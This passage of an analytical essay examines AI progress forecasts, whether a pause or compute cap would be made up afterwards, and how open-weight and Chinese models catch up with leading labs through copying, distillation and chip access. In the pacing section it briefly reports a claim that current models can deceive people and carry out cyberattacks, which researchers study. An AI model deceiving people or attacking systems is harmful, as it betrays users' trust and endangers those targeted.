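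Training compute could also have caused the second acceleration, and the effect would be temporary if companies had merely brought spending forward. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explanation, as is a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. According to 机器之心, McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Greenblatt had guessed ten times that number for Mythos Preview. Because McCandlish said only "most" models, Mythos Preview could still have had an unusually large training run, but his statement weakens the case that Todd's second explanation accounts for the whole year.

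A series of jumps can also be a faster trend. Large improvements look like isolated events when labs find one every two years, but if labs start to find one every six months, progress is faster for as long as they keep up that pace, even though each improvement raises the level of capability only once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. AI progress would then be helping to bring the jumps closer together, and the distinction between a jump and compounding progress would depend on what produces the next jump.

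### Predictions for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats the acceleration as lasting. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

They then forecast when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones, a milestone they call Superhuman AI Researcher:

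| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's usefulness per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

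Most of these methods assume only that a recent trend continues, so their dates depend on the acceleration not fading but don't require progress to compound further. The full model includes feedback, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. But selecting runs that match a surprisingly large speed-up also favours those with strong feedback. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

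The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its tests overstate recent progress, more than one of the forecasts will be too early.

The readings of the acceleration imply different gains on the AECI in 2027. The table below starts from the old pace of 15.5 points a year and METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast. The second row uses the earlier illustrative AI example, and the last row assumes the pace doubles again during the year.

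| Reading | Pace during 2027, relative to the old trend | Gain by mid-2027 | Gain by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more jumps, now over | 1.0 | 8 points | 16 points |
| AI's help stays as large as it is now | Falls from 1.9 to 1.4 | 13 | 25 |
| A steady faster trend | 1.9 | 15 | 29 |
| Compounding progress | Rises from 1.9 to 3.8 | 18 | 42 |

If compute had been brought forward and then returned to schedule, the gain would be smaller than in the first row, because the old trend would first have to catch up. The same would be true if a breakthrough had used up ideas that researchers would otherwise have found in 2027.

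By the end of the year, a jump and a compounding trend would be 26 points apart, far more than the uncertainty in one model's score. The two middle rows would differ by only four points, so it could take until 2028 or later to tell from benchmark scores alone whether AI's help is still growing. Companies could answer that sooner by publishing the figures on AI-led research and chip use that Anthropic has proposed, and doing so regularly, since one set of figures can't show whether either is growing.

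## Would a pause or slowdown be made up afterwards?

As AI progress sped up in 2026, some people building AI began to call for a slowdown. One objection is that labs would make up the lost progress as soon as a pause ended, perhaps dangerously fast.

### The overhang argument

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains the concern that AI would catch up quickly after a pause, using a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that is then completely repealed. Chip makers keep improving their chips during the ban. When it ends, labs can train models with far more computation than before, so capability jumps, or grows extremely fast, until it is back on its old trend. Safety researchers then have little time to study each new level of capability, and society has little time to get used to it, so steady progress might have been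 safer.

Better chips would provide only a small part of the increase in compute needed to return to trend after a five-year ban. Training compute for the leading models has grown about fourfold a year, which would add up to a thousandfold in five years. If chips deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, they would account for only a 3.7-fold increase in that time. To return to trend at once, labs would have to spend nearly 280 times as much on a training run as they did before the ban. They would have needed the same increase without a ban, but could have paid for it in stages, as each generation of models brought in more money. After a one-year halt, they would need to spend only about three times as much.

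Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote *Cruxes for overhang* for AI Impacts, expects progress after a pause to fall somewhere between catching up fully and resuming at the old rate, but doesn't know where.

Whether labs could catch up after a pause depends partly on how much AI progress comes from computation and how much from research. Suppose someone had trained a model in 2018 with as much computation as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computation matters most, and labs could catch up by buying chips. If it would have been much worse, labs also needed the research done in between.

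Labs also learn from training runs. A run of 10^28 calculations would go better if the lab had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman can't say how much better. Some algorithms help mainly in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 calculations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that can't train larger models has trouble finding out which of its ideas would help more at larger scales.

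Feedback also makes full catch-up less likely, because a halted lab misses out on the revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data that better models would have brought in.

Overhang causes a burst of progress only if labs evade the restriction or it ends suddenly. It could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or the government repealed it out of fear of a rival country. If the government instead raised a ceiling on training compute step by step, labs would use up the overhang gradually.

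### A search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger, also at AI Impacts, looked for overhang in the history of other technologies. He used several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time. He searched them for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted this as overhang only if something outside the technology caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery.

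Heninger found no good example of progress catching up to its earlier trend after a pause. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and the only new record before 1963 was set in 1947. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years. They did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress paused again.

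The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up with its trend, but the stall came from a difficulty within the technology, unlike a deliberate pause. The next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once instead of the usual one. US Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, was a ban that ended completely, but Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

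Heninger also compares AI with nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Some advocates believe looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If the overhang model applied in full, costs should instead drop to where the old trend would have taken them by now, about a million times lower, which no one expects. But the trend covers only 1963 to 1966, and Heninger doubts it would have continued for long. The comparison also relies on advocates' expectations, not on observations of what happened after a restriction ended.

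The survey is good evidence that visible catch-up is rare, but it doesn't show how likely catch-up is after a pause like the one people propose for AI. Heninger does not count how many of the technologies had a pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving. If only a few did, one partial catch-up among them would not be a low rate. The growth model also predicts slow catch-up in most technologies, because research on them grows slowly. Catch-up with a half-life like the 23 years calculated earlier for the US economy would look much like progress resuming at its old rate on a graph. The model predicts faster catch-up for AI, because AI's inputs grow many times faster.

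### Why AI might not catch up

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. One is that temporary restrictions tend to last. The coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. Even when a ban ends, some restrictions often remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

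A ban can also drive away money and people. Investors fund a young technology because they expect future returns, and a ban makes those returns doubtful. Investors could come back quickly once the ban ended, but it would take longer to replace researchers who had changed careers or students who had chosen another field.

The last reason is that a pause could weaken demand for the chips AI depends on. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised ones. If they bought fewer chips, chip makers would have less reason and less money to improve them. By contrast, makers of land speed record cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so a halt in record attempts did not slow the improvement of jet engines.

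The supply of computing power for AI might keep growing during a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic used at most about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a pause stopped research on stronger models but let companies keep selling the ones they had, most of the demand for chips could remain. The wartime evidence also suggests costs keep falling somewhat even when production stops. How much investment would continue is harder to predict, because many investors are paying for data centres in the expectation of better models.

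How much of the delay lasts depends largely on whether those investors keep increasing their spending. Better chips account for only about 19 percent of the normal growth in compute. Suppose that compute is the only research input, and that during a one-year halt chips keep improving but spending stays flat. By a rough calculation, labs would end the year about ten months behind schedule on compute, and AI would eventually be about ten months late too. If spending also kept growing on schedule, the whole delay would fade.

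### What slower growth in compute would do

Even without a ban, labs may have to slow down if they can't keep raising their spending at the current pace. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025).

They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, so that

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

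Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from one percent more effective compute. Algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with experiment compute as the only research input. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If labs always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two formulas combine into

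growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single value of γ explained about 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within the families, and about 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently the larger models used their training compute. The evidence is limited to these two families, and the returns seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

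A lasting slowdown delays distant milestones most. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 arrives in 2032, and one due in 2034 arrives in 2040. The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly. In that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time, a harder milestone, arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

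Two checks in the paper change the estimated effect in opposite directions. If human researchers also contribute to progress and their number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. If the returns to compute are levelling off, the delays get longer, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven.

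No one can test the forecast yet, because the projected slowdown hasn't started, but newer data make its assumptions look weaker. The paper used a time horizon doubling time of seven months, while Tadepalli's more recent figure, for models since 2023, is about 131 days. In the paper's model, compute would have had to grow about 60 percent faster to explain the difference, but METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also been falling much faster. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes much of the recent acceleration to more efficient use of compute.

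The model might still fit this evidence if labs have expanded their experiment compute much faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects Anthropic has. But the model leaves out AI labour, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail once AI labour could drive progress without more compute. If AI already does much of the research, slower compute growth would slow progress less at first than the paper predicts, though it would still have some effect because AI workers run on chips too.

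In this model, if compute later returned to its old path, the time horizon would also return to its old path within a few years. For compute to return, labs would first have to make up all the chip purchases they had missed.

### What each restriction stops

Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a policy can slow AI only by reducing an input to research or by making labs use their inputs less efficiently. How long the delay lasts depends on which inputs keep growing in the meantime.

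The table compares four policies that each last one year and then end completely. It uses the earlier illustrative example, with all normal growth in research input coming from outside AI. For simplicity, compute is the only research input in the second and fourth rows.

| Policy | What stops | What carries on | Delay when the policy ends | One year later | Two years later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
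| Cap on training runs | Larger training runs | Research and chip supply | 0.50 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reallocation of compute | Most experiments | Chip supply and sales | 0.51 | 0.28 years | 0.15 years | 0 |
| Research halt | All work on stronger models | Chip supply and hiring | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Freeze on chip supply | Growth in compute | Research with existing chips | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 years |

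The freeze on chips has the smallest effect at first and the largest in the end. Researchers keep their existing chips, so they lose little progress during the year. But when supply starts growing again, they are a year behind schedule on compute and stay there. The delay would fade only if chip makers later made up the missing production.

The cap on training runs has the least lasting effect. The table assumes that algorithms normally provide half of all progress, so a one-year cap delays progress by half a year. Once the cap ends, labs can use the improved algorithms and all the accumulated chips in their next run, and the delay disappears when they finish it. The delay would last longer if labs first needed to learn from the intermediate models they couldn't train under the cap.

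In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even so, Anthropic would make up almost all of the lost time. Both can be right, because Amodei is talking about the next model and Lifland about a more distant milestone.

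Caps on training are also hard to define. A limit of 10^26 calculations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would then miss dangerous training runs too. Better data can also take the place of more computation. In small experiments with methods and data from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

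Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss instead. Kaplan explains that labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limit would cover gains from better data and algorithms as well as from more computation. But labs could still improve their models with reinforcement learning or use the time to develop better training methods. Lorica describes these as Anthropic's main worries. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that labs could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have a higher loss but could still be extremely capable.

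Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose restricting research itself. Companies would report how they use their chips, outside auditors would check the reports, and research on stronger models could use at most a fixed share of the total. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and speeds it up enormously, by about a year.

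That figure is plausible as a rough order of magnitude. In their illustration, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on research into stronger models, so a 15 percent cap would cut its research compute by a factor of about four. If compute grows fourfold a year, the company would have about as much for research as it had a year earlier. But the cap has to stay in place to keep that delay, because the chips moved off research would be serving customers, and the company could move them back within days of the cap ending. Larsen and Dean see the year as time to agree on something more durable.

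A waiting period stops labs from using a new model in their own research for a set time, which weakens the feedback from AI to AI research. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that matches the best human researchers by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are all median results from a model with wide uncertainty. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow AI sooner and a waiting period to have more long-term benefits, so they would ideally combine the two.

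### The debate over pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take pacing to mean controlling when AI reaches a given level of capability (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to slow down to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

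Amodei argues that the case for slowing down is much stronger now than in 2023, when researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time because the models were too primitive to teach them much about the dangers of AI. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use them to study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

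The growth model offers another reason to slow down later rather than earlier. In the illustrative example, a one-year research halt causes a delay of nearly eight months for a capability that was one year away, but only a month for one that was five years away, because labs have more time to catch up. A delay that eventually fades can therefore be useful if the dangerous capability is close.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. The essay proposes safety tests, independent evaluators working within companies, limits on the pace of progress, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

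Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to make AI safe once it is far more capable than people, which is longer than the US lead over China. The pause would therefore serve mainly to gain time and show China that the US is serious about an international agreement. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. A short pause could have a lasting effect if it led to a lasting agreement, even if labs could quickly make up the lost technical progress.

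Others expect a pause to backfire. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls halting AI and then resuming in a worse position a blunder. Leicht still wants governments to be able to slow AI down by limiting inputs, requiring models to pass safety tests before development continues, or limiting how much progress labs can make at a time. Slower progress could protect the industry from harsher measures later, because a frightened government without a well-designed policy might simply shut down a lab or two.

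People who make the overhang argument also fear that progress would be fastest just after a pause. In the illustrative example, labs restart after a one-year research halt at 1.73 times their previous speed. If AI was already close to being dangerous, they would move through the most important stage faster than without the halt. Stein-Perlman considers time near that stage especially valuable, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the risks. A cap that loosened gradually would avoid the burst of progress, but governments would have to keep it in place for longer, and companies would have to believe they couldn't wait it out.

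When critics argue that a pause would gain little time, they weaken their objection that it would delay AI's benefits. If labs quickly return to the old trend, those benefits are postponed only briefly. A lasting delay would postpone new medicines and economic growth for longer, but safety researchers would also keep the time they gained.

Some of that safety work may not require a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take compute for safety research either from its customers or from its work on stronger models. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the company makes no extra effort, and 51 percent if it moves compute from customers to safety research. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from work on stronger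 models lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages come from assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. If researchers need years to think, or need to see how people use each generation of models, extra compute could not replace the time that a pause would give them.

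## Do labs and countries that fall behind catch up?

Many shocks affect only one developer. A lab can lose its best researchers, or a country can lose access to chips, while everyone else carries on as before. Unlike after a setback to the frontier, the ideas the follower missed already exist elsewhere, and learning them usually takes fewer resources than discovering them.

### The advantage of being behind

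Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, asked how quickly people take up new techniques. They assumed that users of a technology improve faster the further they are behind the best available knowledge. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied the idea to countries and added the progress a follower makes on its own. In simplified form,

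follower's growth = g0 + c × gap

Here g0 is growth from the follower's own research, c is the speed of copying, and the gap is the distance to the leader on a logarithmic scale. If the leader grows at gF, the gap stops changing when the two growth rates are equal:

steady gap = (gF − g0)/c

When the gap is larger than this, the follower grows faster than the leader and the gap shrinks. When it is smaller, there is less to copy and the gap widens. The follower therefore ends up growing as fast as the leader, even if its own research is much slower, but it never catches up. Any departure from the steady gap has a half-life of ln 2/c.

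Suppose the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, the follower's own research yields 7, and the catch-up rate c is 1.5 per year. The steady gap is then 7/1.5, or 4.7 points, which is four months of frontier progress. Any deviation from that gap halves every 5.5 months. If the follower halts for six months, its lag rises from four months to ten. The lag falls to seven months by 5.5 months after the follower resumes, and to 5.5 months by eleven months after.

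Now suppose the leader halts for a year instead. The follower draws level after about 5.5 months, and from then on it has nobody to copy and gains only 7 points a year. By the end of the year, the frontier has risen by about 4 points instead of 14, a delay of almost nine months. Copying can't make up that delay, because nobody has the missing ideas. Whether it fades depends on research inputs, as with any other shock to the frontier. (If a rival's own research was as good as the leader's, the frontier would lose much less.)

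The table compares three followers that are all four months behind but depend on copying to different degrees, because the lag alone doesn't show how vulnerable a follower is.

| Points a year from own research | Copying speed c | Half-life of a setback | Long-run lag if own research halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 months | 4 months |
| 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 0.43 | 19 months | 16 months |

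The follower that only copies recovers fastest and loses nothing when its research budget shrinks, while the one that does most of its own research loses the most. The follower's long-run growth rate stays the same in all three cases.

A follower also falls further behind when the leader speeds up. If the frontier's pace doubled to 28 points a year, the follower in the middle row would eventually be 14 points behind instead of 4.7, but its lag in time would grow only from four months to six.

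That assumes copying can speed up without limit. Benhabib and Spiegel also consider a version in which copying has a maximum speed, because a country far behind may be unable to use the newest technology. If copying could add at most 10 points a year, the same follower could never gain more than 17 points a year, and a leader gaining 28 would keep getting further ahead.

The version with a maximum better fit data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with US productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. They derived the threshold from the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. By 1995, only four countries were still below the updated threshold.

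### How far behind are the followers?

The usual evidence on catch-up in AI comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are Chinese, while the leading American labs mostly keep their weights private, so the lag of open-weight models also roughly measures China's lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one on an index of many tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the ECI, and *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) uses METR's time horizons. For cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) give estimates.

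| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | To October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Time horizon | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

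The lag has stayed within a few months while the frontier has moved a long way, as the catch-up model predicts. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

But the estimates are too rough to show whether the lag is slowly growing or shrinking. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open model comes out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* estimates that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Whether a trend line points up or down therefore depends on which of these two models it starts with.

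The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be more accurate. Even a single data set can yield two estimates of the lag. Edwards and Emberson report an average gap of four months, or 8 ECI points, but at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months.

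Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up with closed ones. Their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would match closed ones in about eleven months. Those rates may not continue, because in the catch-up model followers slow down as they run out of things to copy.

American labs fall behind too. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in early December, by Raschka's count. Google partly caught up in October, when Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Within three weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174.

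### How followers copy

Published research gives every lab the same starting point, and rivals can learn something even from a method that is kept secret. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained its first reasoning models, but rivals could see from the models' scores that the approach worked. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 reached a similar level 130 days after the first closed reasoning model, and DeepSeek then published its method.

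Followers can also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

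It is unclear how much distillation contributes. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one of several factors.

Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train, about an eleventh of its highly uncertain figure for GPT-5. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, general progress explains a factor of about 2.3 in that gap, and the slightly lower score explains about 1.3. The remaining factor of nearly four could come from distillation, but it could also come from good engineering or an error in the figure for GPT-5.

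People carry ideas between companies too. In late 2025, Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised its AI lab as much compute as any rival, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, its Muse Spark model scored 155 on the ECI, less than three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta added researchers and chips at about the same time, so its recovery doesn't show which mattered more.

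Finally, AI results get cheaper to reproduce over time. Algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, so matching the best result costs about an eighth as much after a year and half as much after four months. A follower can therefore stay four months behind the leader on a smaller budget, even without distillation or new staff.

### What chip controls have done

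The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, a rival with a seventh as much is 17 months behind on compute. Chinese models trail US models by much less than that, so either copying makes up most of the difference or the national totals understate what the best Chinese labs can use.

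Chinese labs have had ways around the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Labs could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

A short, stable lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. In the catch-up model, a permanent restriction lengthens the lag to a new constant level, so the lag would be stable whether the controls had added six months or nothing. To measure their effect, we would need to know how far behind Chinese labs would have been without them. In the earlier table, halving a follower's own research adds zero to twelve months to its lag, depending on how much the follower relies on copying.

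Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required companies to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

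Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A lab that is 64 days behind at each release would be about five months behind on average if it released a model every six months. If it released one every year, it would be about eight months behind on average and 14 months behind just before the next release. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole if other Chinese labs released strong models in between.

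Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 15 days before the rule took effect, so the current lag doesn't reflect the rule's effect. With the example's half-life of 5.5 months, only half of the eventual effect would appear by May 2027. The real effect could take longer to appear, because labs may already have finished training their next models.

### When the leader pulls away

We have assumed so far that a lead does not affect the leader's own growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, drops this assumption. It models two rival blocs of countries after one gains a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the work people can.

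The core of the model has two gaps, one in the quality of the technology and one in how widely each bloc uses it. Once the leader's initial advantages have ended, they change as follows:

change in technology gap = b × usage gap − c × technology gap

change in usage gap = d × technology gap − e × usage gap

As before, c is the speed at which the follower copies technology, and e is the speed at which its use of AI catches up. The other two terms favour the leader, because wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology (b), and better technology encourages wider use (d). If c and e are positive, the gaps close when c × e is larger than b × d and grow when it is smaller.

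In one of Sytsma's scenarios, b and d are both 0.9 and c and e are both 0.2. Because b × d (0.81) is much larger than c × e (0.04), both gaps double about once a year until the leader runs short of chips. In another scenario, b is 0.05, d is 0.1, and c and e are both 0.25, and the gaps eventually halve about every four years.

A chip shortage slows the leader but can also help it stay ahead. The richer bloc can afford more new chips, which let it use more AI, learn more and earn more. If this loop is strong enough, the follower remains short of chips indefinitely. And if AI speeds up its own development, c can be negative, so a technology gap widens even without wider use of AI.

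Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with initial advantages that lasted from 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them, and in about half, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. A longer initial advantage made gaps that large more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. Whether a lead lasted depended much more on the feedback than on the size of the original shock.

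These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew c evenly from a range in which five eighths of the values are negative, and every negative value makes the gap grow, so the blocs had to diverge in most of the simulations. When c was positive, the blocs converged in slightly more than half of the runs. Of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a negative c.

The range may also leave out the fastest copying. Its highest value of c is 0.3, a half-life of 2.3 years, and all three followers in the earlier table copy faster than that. But Sytsma's technology gap covers whole economies, which may adopt new methods more slowly than AI labs do. Sytsma adds in a footnote that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, the gap would tend to end up very large but finite.

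In some of the simulations, the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips. The strongest action prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where c was positive, but in only 12 percent of those where AI was speeding up its own development.

Parts of this feedback already exist between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have used their growing revenue to expand compute faster than the rest of the industry. According to Epoch AI, xAI, a rival outside the top two, agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips for up to $15 billion a year. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback.

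Anthropic's rise shows that a lab can overcome a rival's lead in spending. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet by December 2026 it had the top-scoring public model on Raschka's index.

### Models that outsiders can't see

All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own as soon as it is finished, the true lag is three months longer than the public one.

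A longer wait before release need not lengthen the public lag. Followers can't distil a model they can't use, so suppose they learn only from released models. In the earlier example, they would settle four months behind the public frontier whether leaders held their models back for one month or ten, but the true lag would be five months in the first case and 14 in the second. The leader could also use the unreleased model in its own research, which would strengthen the feedback in Sytsma's model.

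If leaders were holding models back for longer and longer, the public frontier should slow down. A lab that added six months to its release delay over a year would release only six months' worth of progress in that year. The public frontier has not slowed in 2026, but faster internal progress could hide a growing delay. If a lab's internal pace had doubled, it could add those six months and still appear to improve at its old rate.

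METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes it more plausible that labs are holding back their best models. But Claude Fable 5.2's record score suggests that much of the progress is reaching the public. Labs could settle the question by publishing their internal models' scores and the dates they finished training them. Chinese labs would have to do the same, because they may be holding models back too.
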